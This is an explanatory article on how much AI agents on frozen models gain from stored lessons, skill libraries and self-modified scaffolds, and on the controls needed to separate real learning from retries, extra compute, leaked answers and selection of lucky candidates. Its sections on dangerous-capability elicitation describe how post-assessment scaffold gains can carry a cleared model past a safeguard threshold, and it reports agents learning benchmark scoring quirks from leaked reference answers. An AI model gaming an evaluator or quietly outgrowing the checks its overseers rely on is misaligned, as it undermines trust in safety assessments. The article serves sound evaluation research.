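# How much AI agents gain from stored memory, skill libraries and rewriting their own scaffolds

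## Frozen models, scaffolds and what an agent can store

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works on a task over many steps, such as looking something up, running a command, reading the result and choosing what to do next. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and search the web. The model normally stops changing when its developer finishes training it, but the agent can keep improving. The program around the model can store records of earlier attempts, written lessons, reusable procedures and even improved versions of its own code, and give them to the model on later tasks. Researchers study this under several names, including agent memory, continual learning and self-improvement.

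Gains from stored memory, skill libraries and scaffold changes matter to people who build agents and to people who test models for dangerous abilities, usually before release. If the same model can do noticeably more a few months later without further training, the test only described the model with the set-up used at the time. How much more it can do has to be measured, and the result depends heavily on the baseline chosen.

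### What stays fixed and what changes

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are the model's weights, which training algorithms adjust when the model makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A frozen model's weights do not change during an experiment or a deployment. Most agents run on frozen models because constant retraining costs too much, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes an agent that writes and revises its own procedures. Retraining can also damage abilities the model already had, and every new version needs a fresh round of safety tests.

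A frozen model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Each call starts with the same weights and whatever text the program supplies, which is called the model's context. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) complain in *Learning on the Job* that an agent can therefore resolve a hard customer request today and have to start over when the same request comes in tomorrow.

An agent's scaffold is everything it has besides the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Many papers say "harness" instead, and *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, treats the two words as near-synonyms. The smallest of these agents, Mini-SWE-agent, takes about 100 lines of Python. It sends the task to the model, runs the shell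 command the model returns, adds the output to the list of messages and sends the list back to the model, repeating until the work ends or the agent hits a limit on steps or cost. By contrast, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 tools, a permission system and plug-ins.

Agents usually discard that list of messages when the task ends. Anything meant to help with later tasks has to be saved in a memory store, which is text or code kept outside the model between tasks and loaded back into its context later.

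### The loop on one task

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The customer paid half with a gift card and half with a bank card. The agent looks up the order, refunds the full price to the bank card and closes the conversation. This is a mistake because the shop refunds each payment to the card it came from.

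An evaluator is whatever scores an attempt. Here it might be a nightly check on the payments database, which reports a failure. The scaffold gives the model the conversation and the evaluator's result, and prompts it to write a lesson. The model writes, "When a customer has paid partly by gift card, do not refund everything to the bank card." The scaffold saves the sentence. A week later, another customer returns a toaster that was also paid for partly by gift card. The agent searches its store before acting and finds the lesson. With that sentence added to its context, the model splits the refund between the gift card and the bank card.

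The agent reads from the store, acts, receives feedback and writes to the store. *Memento-Skills* uses the same cycle but adds a first step in which the agent observes the task.

How an agent reads and writes its memory matters a good deal. The banking agent that Tablan and colleagues built sees a stored lesson only if it chooses to search for it. It stores lessons only after a conversation has ended, so that a confident mistake halfway through cannot contaminate the store. If the agent learns only that it failed, it may record what to avoid, such as "not all to the bank card" in the kettle case, but not a correct procedure, because it cannot verify one. If someone later supplies the right sequence of actions, it can write the positive rule, "split it in proportion to the payments".

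No weight changed between the kettle and the toaster. *Memento-Skills* has a formula for why the behaviour changes anyway. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that an agent with store E takes action a in situation s is

P(a | s, E) = Σ μ(r | s, E) · p(a | s, r)

where the sum runs over the records r in the store. The term μ(r | s, E) is the chance that the search picks record r, and p(a | s, r) is the chance that the frozen model takes action a with s and r in its context. The function p stays the same throughout. When the store gains a record, different text can reach the model and the sum comes out differently. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model splits such refunds correctly 30% of the time without the lesson and 90% of the time with it, and that the search finds the lesson in 80% of the relevant cases and something useless in the rest. The agent then succeeds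 in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of cases.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists four conditions for a stored record to help an agent: the record has to remain in the store, the search has to retrieve it, the model has to use it, and using it has to improve the result. Keeping a complete archive meets only the first condition.

### What an agent can write down

The least processed thing an agent can store is a trajectory, the full record of what it observed, what it did and what resulted in one attempt. The kettle conversation with all its database lookups is a trajectory. Storing the whole trajectory keeps all the information, but it is long, and Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, warn that raw trajectories include the agent's errors and unnecessary steps.

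A reflection is a written self-critique of an attempt, which the scaffold gives to the model at the next attempt. The note about gift cards began as a reflection. If it stays in the store to help with other customers, it becomes a more general lesson, and a scaffold can then merge many lessons into fewer. The system in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) extracts one to three short instructions from each attempt and merges them into guidelines, each with a count of the lessons that support it. The paper draws on hundreds of trajectories from IBM's CUGA agent and another system, and it attributes few of the failures to missing knowledge. Instead, the model had the right programming interface but mishandled results that came in several pages, or it picked the wrong person from the user's contacts. A reminder of a sentence or two could plausibly prevent such mistakes, even in a large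 model.

Skills are procedures that a skill library stores as code or written instructions, and the agent retrieves them by description. In *Memento-Skills*, each skill is a folder with a specification, prompts and helper scripts. The shop's agent might keep a script that reads the payment record and calculates both refunds, so the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic. Skills are now used outside research too. Nine of the eleven coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined support them in a common file format.

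A self-modifying agent can also edit the source code of its own scaffold. For example, it could add a step that checks the payment method before every refund, and that step would run even if a search failed to find the lesson. Ren and colleagues describe such a change as a scaffold update that is driven by signals from the agent's own runs and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They regard scaffold changes as faster than retraining and easier to undo.

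Candidate programs are a different case because each one is a possible answer to the problem. A program database is a scored archive of these programs, for example ones that plan a delivery route. The scaffold picks a few good ones and prompts the frozen model with them to write a better one. The evaluator scores the result, which is added to the archive. Over time the archive accumulates increasingly good route planners, but the agent may be no better at anything else.

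Unlike stored memory or a rewritten scaffold, fine-tuning a model on its own trajectories changes the model's weights. The result is a different model, and an assessor would have to test its abilities again.

### Scores

The simplest score is pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. Running exactly k attempts per task gives a noisy figure, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, run a larger number n, count the correct attempts c, and compute for each task

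1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. Averaging over tasks gives pass@k. With 3 correct attempts out of 10, a task contributes 30% to pass@1 and 1 − 21/252, or about 92%, to pass@5. One might be tempted to plug the 30% into 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, which gives 83%, but that shortcut is biased and comes out too low on average.

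Chen and colleagues note that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that knows the test answers choose the best of k attempts. This suits a programmer with good unit tests, but not a shop issuing a refund, where only one attempt can be used. Pass@k also rises with k for an agent that stores nothing, so a fair comparison gives agents with and without storage the same number of attempts.

Pass^k, which is easily confused with pass@k, is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all k attempts. Tablan and colleagues use it to measure reliability. If an agent has a 70% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, pass@4 is 99% and pass^4 is 24%.

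Gains also need units, because a rise from 20% to 30% can be reported as ten percentage points or as a relative rise of 50%. *Memento-Skills* reports gains of 13.7 points (26.2% relative) on one benchmark and 20.8 points (116.2% relative) on another. These figures imply starting scores of about 52% and 18%, so much of the contrast between the relative gains comes from the second benchmark's low starting score.

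### Two gains from one frozen model

Let A(M, S, E) be the score of model M with scaffold S and store E, on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed evaluator. S includes the code that searches and updates the memory, and E is what the memory contains. Say an agent begins with scaffold S0 and an empty store and ends with scaffold S′ and store E′. Its gain over the start is

A(M, S′, E′) − A(M, S0, empty)

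Papers on agent memory mostly report this quantity, which is reasonable for testing whether a method works. Its size depends on how good S0 was. The baseline agent of Tablan and colleagues could already search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents, so their comparison measures only what memory adds to that search. The same memory would probably have shown a larger gain over a baseline without search. Where S′ differs from S0, the gain combines the effects of new code and stored experience. Running S′ again with the store wiped separates the two, a comparison that *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also recommends.

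Someone who tests a model for dangerous abilities does not stop at S0. The work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test is called elicitation. The techniques in UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute, include prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and agent scaffolds. Let S* be the best scaffold the assessor found. The assessed level is then A(M, S*, empty), with an empty store because the assessor tests a copy that has not yet been at work anywhere. The gain over the assessed level is

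A(M, S′, E′) − A(M, S*, empty)

An agent's gain over its own starting score can be much larger than its gain over what an assessor had already achieved with the same model. In a hypothetical case, an agent starts at 20%, while an assessor using the same frozen model with a better scaffold gets 45%. After months of storing lessons and revising its code, the agent reaches 50%. It has gained 30 points over its starting score, a relative rise of 150%, but only 5 points over the assessor's score. The assessor could already get the other 25 points with the better scaffold. If the agent had ended at 40%, it would have doubled its score and still been 5 points below the assessor's.

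Suppose the tasks involve breaking into computer systems, and the developer has decided that a score of 48% calls for stronger safeguards. The model was cleared at 45% and now scores 50%, so the 5-point gain over the assessed level puts it over the line. The 30 points have no bearing on the decision. Anyone who cleared a model on the strength of a test therefore needs to know the gain over the assessed level, because it shows whether the clearance still holds. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without an account of the elicitation, a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's AI Code of Practice requires its signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match it to the capabilities of potential misusers.

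Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that developers will find it increasingly hard to foresee what others build around their models. A scaffold costs little compared with training, and anyone can copy it once its design is public. But they concede that most systems built on frontier models don't meaningfully extend what those models can do, and that standard tools and prompting techniques are now so common that they don't change the safety judgement. In the notation above, S* already includes these standard tools and techniques.

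The elicitation gap is the difference between the assessed level and what someone could later get from the same model. Nobody can measure it in full, because someone may always find a better scaffold. A sound measurement of a 5-point gain over the assessed level shows that the gap was at least 5 points. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggested adding a safety margin to allow for the unmeasured part.

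## Telling learning from extra attempts, extra compute and leaked answers

An agent's score can rise even if it has learned nothing that would help on a new task. The agent may have had more attempts at each task or used more computation in each attempt. Its memory may contain answers to the test. Its developers may also have tried many versions and reported the one that happened to score highest.

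Suppose the shop's refund agent solved 40% of a set of test cases when it was new, and its developers report 65% after a month of storing lessons. (These numbers are invented.) The agent had one attempt per case in the first test and three in the second. A copy without memory solves 50% with three attempts, and 53% if it may also take as many steps as the memory agent. The developers then find that some notes in the memory store contain answers to test cases, and removing those notes lowers the memory agent's score from 65% to 61%. The developers had also picked this version because it scored best of several on the same cases. On a fresh set of equally hard cases, it solves 58%, and the copy without memory still solves 53%.

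Of the 25 points, 10 came from extra attempts, 3 from extra computation, 4 from leaked answers and 3 from picking the winner. The remaining 5 came from learning that carries over to new cases. These effects can overlap, so running the checks in another order might have given a somewhat different split.

If an assessor has already paid for three attempts and longer runs, only those last 5 points are a gain over the assessed level.

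### A ladder of baselines

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* extends the comparison with a wiped store to all the state that an agent accumulates. The benefit of that state at point t in the sequence of tasks is

ΔP(t) = P_stateful(t) − P_reset(t)

where P is the score. The stateful agent and the reset copy need the same model, task input, context budget, retrieval budget and computation. Even then, a positive difference doesn't show which part of the state helped, because an agent may carry over its conversation history and the state of its tools as well as its memory store. With an external store, researchers can narrow this down by switching off writing, switching off reading or clearing the store.

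Other baselines rule out other explanations. A full-history baseline puts the whole record of past tasks into the model's context. If the memory system only matches this baseline, the benefit came from having more text, not from choosing or organising it well. A static-retrieval baseline lets the agent search a fixed collection of documents, which tests whether accumulating experience adds anything.

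| Possible source of a gain | Control that removes it |
|---|---|
| More attempts per task | Agent without memory, with the same number of attempts and the same feedback |
| More computation per attempt | Agent without memory, with the same token budget |
| More text in the context | Full history in the context; shuffled or irrelevant memories |
| A useful fixed body of knowledge | Static retrieval |
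| Leaked answers and repeated tasks | Held-out tasks, with duplicates and answers kept out of the store |
| Picking the luckiest candidate | A re-test of the winner on fresh tasks |

The right control depends on the mechanism. An agent that writes reflections between attempts, such as Reflexion, has to beat plain retries. A program database has to beat the same number of programs sampled from the model without the database. Baselines are also missing outside agent research. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to build simple baselines for 36 published deep-learning studies, and these matched or beat the published method in 12.

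### What retries achieve on their own

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hippo*, measured what an agent gains from retries when it stores nothing. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites such as an online shop, a discussion forum and the code-hosting service GitLab. Averaged equally over four sites, the agent succeeded in 64.3% of single attempts. If every task had that chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of eight failures in a row would be

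(1 − 0.643)^8 ≈ 0.0003

and eight attempts would solve 99.97% of the tasks. The agent actually solved 73.6% of them at least once.

The calculation fails because it treats all tasks as equally hard. If task i has success probability p_i, the expected share solved within eight attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^8 over the tasks. Putting the average probability into the formula instead gives a much higher number. Both measurements can be reproduced by a simple model in which the agent solves 73.6% of the tasks with probability 87% on each attempt and never solves the other 26.4%. A single attempt then succeeds 0.736 × 87% ≈ 64% of the time, and eight attempts solve practically all of the first group, or 73.6% of the tasks. Real tasks are presumably more mixed, but the agent failed about a quarter of them eight times in a row, which is very unlikely to be bad luck.

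A fair baseline therefore has to be measured. On these sites, a memory method that reports the share of tasks solved within eight attempts would have to beat 73.6%, not 99.97%. A score of 73% would be nearly 9 points above a single attempt but no better than retrying without the method. Song and colleagues propose as a general rule that a self-improving agent must outperform direct retries under the same feedback and the same definition of success.

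Their own memory system, Hippo, makes eight attempts at each task, compares the successes with the failures, and writes a lesson with the conditions under which it applies. It updates its memory only after all eight attempts, so a lesson can help only on later tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, average single-attempt success rose from 64.2% to 72.9% across five WebArena sites. Retries cannot have inflated this score, because it averages over all attempts instead of counting a task as solved when any one succeeds.

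Song and colleagues put the cost per task at $2.17 with memory and $1.93 without, a rise of 12%, but both figures cover eight attempts. A single attempt without memory would cost about $0.24, a ninth of the with-memory figure. On the four sites where they measured retries, Hippo's single-attempt average is 71.8%. Eight attempts without memory do slightly better than that if the user can recognise a successful one.

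Memory can still help where retries don't. In one of Hippo's examples, the agent had to create a GitLab project and add two people to it. A link inviting the user to add members led only to documentation, and one attempt in eight succeeded. The resulting lesson explained where to find the real control. On four similar tasks, the agent failed all eight attempts without memory and succeeded in all eight with the lesson. Song and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it shows that such a gain is possible but not how common it is.

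*XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lacks the retry baseline. It tests a system in which several agents share lessons, using 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use. The system went through the same questions three times and updated its memory after each question. It had solved 56.4% of them after the first pass, 67.9% after the second and 74.5% after the third, compared with 52.1% for an agent without memory.

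A question counts as solved once any pass has solved it, so the curve can never fall, and the agent without memory had only one pass. Li and colleagues say that their baseline does not control for repeated attempts and that the result does not show generalisation to unseen tasks. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) ran a memoryless agent three times on WebArena's shopping tasks, which gives a rough idea of how much retries help. With each of three models, the share of tasks it solved at least once was 6 to 8 percentage points higher than the share it solved in an average run. If retries helped as much on GAIA, they would explain about a third of XferAgent's 22-point lead. The effect on GAIA may well be different, and measuring it would require running the memoryless agent three times there.

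### Computation within an attempt

A memory system uses extra computation because it calls the model to write, check and search for lessons, and because the retrieved text makes the prompt longer at every step. Hajimiri and colleagues compared three memory systems with a plain agent that had a comparable budget to spend on acting. Agent Workflow Memory stores written workflows, Agent Skill Induction stores Python functions, and ReasoningBank stores strategies drawn from successes and failures. The memory agents could take 10 steps per task and the plain agent 15. A simple rule also removed duplicated text from the web pages that the plain agent read.

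Three memory systems showed no gain over a plain agent on four WebArena sites. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent solved 44.8% of tasks and used about 74,000 tokens per task, while the memory agents solved 39% to 41% and used 83,000 to 107,000. The plain agent also came first with the other two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen 3.6-27B. Longer runs don't seem to fully explain its lead, because with Gemini it still solved about 41.4% when it had only 10 steps and no text removal.

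Hajimiri and colleagues caution that giving agents the same number of steps only roughly equalizes the tokens they use, and that WebArena tasks are mostly self-contained, so they leave little for an agent to remember. Song and colleagues ran the same kind of control, giving the agent without memory 50 steps and the others 30. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the extra steps raised that agent's WebArena score from 64.2% to 65.1%, while Hippo reached 72.9%. Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank again scored close to the agent without memory. So the negative result applies to particular memory systems, and extra steps explain little of Hippo's gain.

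Extra compute can also be used to generate several answers instead of one longer attempt. In *self-consistency*, the model answers a question several times and the most common answer is chosen, so nobody has to know which answer is right. *GitOfThoughts* (Shekar, H S and Krishnan, 2026) compared this method with several kinds of memory on 500 mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model. The model alone solved 66.6%. A majority vote over five answers added 3.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 6.2). The three main memory stores, which retrieved worked solutions to other problems, changed the score by between −0.8 and +1.6 points, and using the same three examples for every problem added 0.4. None of the changes from memory or fixed examples was distinguishable from zero.

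In the same paper, the full GitOfThoughts system scored 47% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 33% for a single model call, but it took about 470 seconds per question instead of 0.7. Shekar and colleagues attribute the 14-point gain to the larger compute budget and to a procedure that argues for each multiple-choice option in turn, not to memory.

*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger gain and includes several compute controls. When an action fails, the system tries up to four small edits from the same starting point and runs an automatic check on each, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a database query. It stores the edits that improve the result, together with conditions for using them. A small, separately trained selector network later decides whether to show the language model a stored edit. The language model stays frozen, and the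 test tasks are not used to build the memory or train the selector.

The average score over mathematics, coding, database queries and logic puzzles rose from 39.0 to 57.5 with the open model gpt-oss-120b and ReAct, a basic scaffold in which the model alternates between acting and reading feedback. Total token use fell from 6.0 million to 4.4 million. The main compute control, which generated five candidates for each action and had a language model pick one, used 9.4 million tokens and scored 37.5.

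This control is weak because it scored below the unaided agent in three of the four combinations of model and scaffold. It also chose among candidates without the automatic checks that COUNTERMEM applies to its edits before storing them. A more informative control is a version of COUNTERMEM that checks alternatives on the current task but stores nothing. It gained 7.1 of the full system's 18.5 points with ReAct as the scaffold, and 3.4 of 8.2 with Reflexion. So about 40% of the gain required no memory across tasks, and the rest came from storage.

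Pu and colleagues also compared complete systems at the same budget of 6 million tokens. COUNTERMEM averaged 63.5 over five domains, 7.8 points more than a version of ReasoningBank given extra trial attempts to learn from. The budget excludes the compute used to train the selector, and the paper does not specify how the tokens were divided between building memory and solving tasks. The comparison makes it less likely that COUNTERMEM scores higher simply because it uses more compute while working, but it doesn't match the systems' total compute.

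### Leaked answers and repeated tasks

The feedback an agent learns from can contain answers. On WebArena, Hippo uses a model as a judge, which receives the official result and the reference answer and then explains what went wrong in each attempt. The part of the system that writes lessons receives the explanation but is not given the answer separately. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation can still include values from the reference answer.

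One of their cases shows how such a leak can help. The agent had to add up a customer's food spending, and it failed all eight attempts. The explanations drew on the reference answer and included the fact that the expected total contained a share of the shipping charge. On a later question about home decoration, the agent answered $260.69 every time without memory. With the lesson in memory, it answered $265.69, which was correct. It had learned to calculate the total the way the benchmark does. A deployed agent could learn this only if a customer or colleague corrected it.

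Leaked answers can also hurt performance. In an earlier version of Hippo, the lesson writer had direct access to reference answers. One task asked for repositories with more than 100 stars, and the correct answer was that there were none. The resulting lesson led the agent to answer that there were none on three related tasks where such repositories existed, and the agent failed all 24 attempts.

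Several results limit how much of Hippo's 8.7-point gain could come from leaked answers. When Song and colleagues replaced the judge with bare success and failure labels, scores fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points depending on the site, or about 3.6 on average weighted by number of tasks. That leaves a gain of about 5 points without explanations based on the answers, although the labels still came from the official evaluator. Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank also received the reference answers in this experiment and barely gained. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, Hippo's judge was given neither the official result nor the reference solution, and success with GPT-5.6 Sol still rose from 81.5% to 88.5%.

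An agent can also do well on repeated tasks by replaying stored answers. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes three kinds of reuse: replaying the same task or a near-duplicate, solving a new variant from the same family, and applying a shared structure to a different task. To test transfer, researchers should exclude duplicates of the test tasks and their answers from the tasks used to build the memory, and report what structure the two sets of tasks share.

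Shekar and colleagues gave a model 200 hard mathematics problems, each with one worked example, and varied how similar the example was to the problem. When the example was the same problem or a rewording of it, the score rose by 12 to 13.5 points. When the example used the same method with different numbers, the score fell by 4.1 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. A model with 32 billion parameters gained 22.5 to 28.5 points from near-copies and again nothing measurable from the shared method. An agent with memory can therefore score well on a benchmark that contains many near-duplicates by finding old answers. This helps an agent that handles the same requests every week, but the benefit won't extend to unfamiliar work.

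These were fairly small models answering single questions, and larger agents can apparently carry over more. One of Hippo's lessons, drawn from a question about the prices of Canon photo printers, told the agent to check all result pages, leave out accessories and remember to submit the answer. On two questions about other brands, written from a different template, success rose from 0 out of 8 on one and 1 out of 8 on the other to 8 out of 8 on both.

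Li and colleagues also tested XferAgent on held-out tasks. They built its memory from the validation questions, froze it and tested the agent on 301 GAIA test questions whose answers were hidden. With GPT-5.6 Luna, XferAgent answered 157 questions correctly (52.2%), compared with 145 (48.2%) without memory. With a Qwen model, the counts were 89 and 83. These gains of about 4 and 2 percentage points are much smaller than the 22 points from repeated passes. The difference between two runs of this size can have a standard deviation of up to 12 questions from chance alone, so the 12-question lead with Luna is only weak evidence of learning. With Luna, all five competing memory systems scored below the agent without memory.

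A second held-out test used 60 questions. The average score over GAIA's three difficulty levels rose from 40.4% with two agents contributing lessons to 55.0% with eight. But the hardest level had only 13 questions and counted for a third of the average, so two more correct answers there produced 5 of the 14.6 points gained. The larger groups had also seen more questions in total, so the test can't separate the effect of more agents from the effect of more experience.

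### Whether the content of the memory matters

Comparing an agent with memory to one without can mislead even on held-out tasks, because the stored text may change the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to its content. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by shuffling the steps of stored trajectories, replacing memories with ones from unrelated tasks, and replacing written lessons with meaningless symbols.

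Irrelevant trajectories clearly hurt performance on most tasks, so the agents were using what the trajectories contained. Written lessons gave a different result. When Zhao and colleagues removed ReasoningBank's lessons, success fell on all four WebArena sites they tested. But when they replaced the lessons with corrupted ones, irrelevant advice or symbols, success hardly changed and sometimes rose slightly. If the only baseline had been an agent without memory, the gain would have been wrongly attributed to the lessons' content.

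COUNTERMEM passes a similar test. With ReAct, stored corrections matched to the current situation raised the score by 18.5 points. Randomly chosen corrections raised it by 0.6, and corrections shuffled between situations lowered it by 1.1. COUNTERMEM's corrections may help because they are specific. Each record contains the failed action, the corrected action and a condition for using it, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that many written lessons were too vague to guide behaviour.

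Averages can also hide tasks that memory makes worse. Pu and colleagues ran 120 tasks in each of five domains with and without memory, and counted the tasks the agent solved only with memory and those it solved only without it. Over the 600 pairs of runs, the first count exceeded the second by 94 with COUNTERMEM and by 13 with ReasoningBank. In formal verification, where the agent must prove that a program is correct, it solved 17 tasks only with COUNTERMEM and 11 only without it.

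### Picking the best of many candidates

Suppose developers build 80 agents, all with a true success rate of 40%, and score each one on 50 tasks. If the outcomes are independent, a score has a standard deviation of

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 6.9 percentage points

The highest of 80 such scores is on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, at 40 + 2.43 × 6.9 ≈ 57%. The developers could report a 17-point improvement even though all the agents are equally good. This overestimate is called selection inflation.

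Scoring all the candidates on more tasks reduces it, because the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

| Tasks per agent | Standard deviation of one score | Expected best score of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 points | 57% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 48% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 45% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 43% |

The developers can also correct for this with less compute by re-testing only the winner on fresh tasks. Its expected score is then 40%, whatever the size of the new test, and a larger test makes the estimate more precise. They must leave out the old results. If they add 150 fresh tasks to the original 50 and report the score on all 200, they should expect about 44%, because the lucky results still count for a quarter of the total. In practice the inflation is often smaller than in this example, since tasks that all agents solve or all agents fail add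 no noise. The problem is most serious for methods that generate many candidates and keep the best, including self-modifying agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Reports on such agents need to give the score on a subset of tasks separately from the score on the full benchmark.

Picking the best of even a few candidates on a small test can mislead. Shekar and colleagues tested their agent with three kinds of memory store on 40 science questions. The agent scored 57.5% without memory and 72.5% with the git store, which keeps lessons in a version-control system. That 15-point gain came from six more correct answers (29 against 23), and its confidence interval ran from −2.5 to +32.5 points. Before reporting the gain as a result, they ran a confirmation test on 98 questions, and the gain was 1.0 point, or one more correct answer. The store that did worst on the small test did best on the larger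 one, and the second-best did worst.

A check on XferAgent's settings gives an idea of how noisy a small test can be. Li and colleagues varied two parameters on 45 held-out questions. According to their logs, the changes did not affect which memories the system selected, yet accuracy ranged from 46.7% to 57.8%, a spread of 11 points.

### Questions to ask of a reported gain

- Did the agent without memory get the same number of attempts, the same feedback and the same definition of success?
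- Does the comparison count all the tokens, including those spent on writing lessons and on building the memory beforehand?
- Could the agent have seen the test tasks, near-copies of them or their answers, and would it get the same feedback in real use?
- Does the gain disappear when someone shuffles the memories or replaces them with irrelevant text?
- How many candidates did the developers try, and did they re-test the winner on fresh tasks?
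- How many tasks does the gain amount to, and how much do the scores vary between identical runs?
- Is the baseline the agent's own starting score, or the best that an assessor could get from the same frozen model?

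## Written self-reflection between attempts

The simplest way for an agent to use memory is to try the same task again with a note about what went wrong. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version. The method scored well above its baselines, but its lead on programming problems disappeared when other researchers compared it with plain retries.

### The loop

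Reflexion uses a language model as both the actor and the self-reflection model. The actor attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. The self-reflection model then reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a few sentences about the mistake and what to do instead. The scaffold adds this text to the memory, resets the task and lets the actor try again with the reflections in its context. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of attempts. The memory holds only the last one to three reflections because the models of the time had short context windows.

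One of the paper's examples comes from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searched the drawers, found a mug on desk 1 and picked it up, then went to desk 2 and tried twice to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. On its second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug, turned on the lamp and succeeded. It still picked up the mug first, so it benefited from knowing where the lamp was, not from concluding that it should have looked for the lamp first.

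### The 2023 results

On ALFWorld, Shinn and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-3 up to 12 attempts at each of 134 tasks. The simulation reported when a task was complete. A hand-written rule ended an attempt if the agent took more than 30 actions or kept repeating an action that got the same response. With written reflections between attempts, the agent eventually solved 130 tasks (97%), 22 percentage points more than when it retried without them. Without reflections, it stopped improving after six or seven attempts.

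HotpotQA consists of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agent attempted 100 of them. After each attempt, it learned whether its answer exactly matched the reference answer, and it could retry until it had failed three times in a row. Reflexion raised accuracy from 39% to 51% with GPT-4, and from 30% to 55% with an older model, text-davinci-003. Agents that retried without reflecting solved none of the questions they had failed the first time. This baseline is surprisingly weak, since retries alone added about nine points on WebArena. Some of Reflexion's gain may also have come from rewording a correct answer until it matched.

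The most widely quoted result is on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, where Reflexion solved 91.0%, compared with 80.1% for a single program from GPT-4. The agent had no access to the official tests. It wrote up to six unit tests of its own, ran its program against them, and reflected if the program failed. The published code allows two rounds of this. Shinn and colleagues report the 91.0% as pass@1 because the agent submits only one program for scoring, although it may have written several.

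Reflexion did not help on every task. On WebShop, where an agent has to find and buy products that fit a customer's request, the runs were stopped after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving. The paper suggests that the task needs more varied searching than the reflections produced.

### Where the feedback comes from

The tests Reflexion wrote were less reliable than an answer key. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, it scored 77.1%, three points below GPT-4 alone. About 1% of the programs that passed the agent's tests on HumanEval were wrong, compared with 16% on MBPP, and the agent submitted those wrong programs without trying again. Of the MBPP programs that failed the agent's tests, 59% were correct.

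Shinn and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed on 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With reflection but no tests, it solved 52%, because it kept editing programs that already worked. With tests but no reflection it solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a written critique needs to be based on reliable feedback.

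Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this more directly. They had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was correct. In the other, the models received no outside information and had to decide for themselves whether to keep an answer. The benchmarks were GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA.

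| Model and benchmark | First answer | After review, with answer key | After two reviews, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The models improved in every case with the answer key and got worse in every case without it. Even the gains with the key are weak evidence of self-correction. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, and GPT-3.5 first got 24.2% of them wrong. Two random guesses among the four remaining options would find the right one half the time, which would raise accuracy to 75.8 + 12.1 = 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% with its written reviews.

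A little algebra shows why unaided review is so hard. Suppose a model answers a share a of the questions correctly. When it reviews its answers, it changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability b, and a wrong answer to a right one with probability f. Its new accuracy is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

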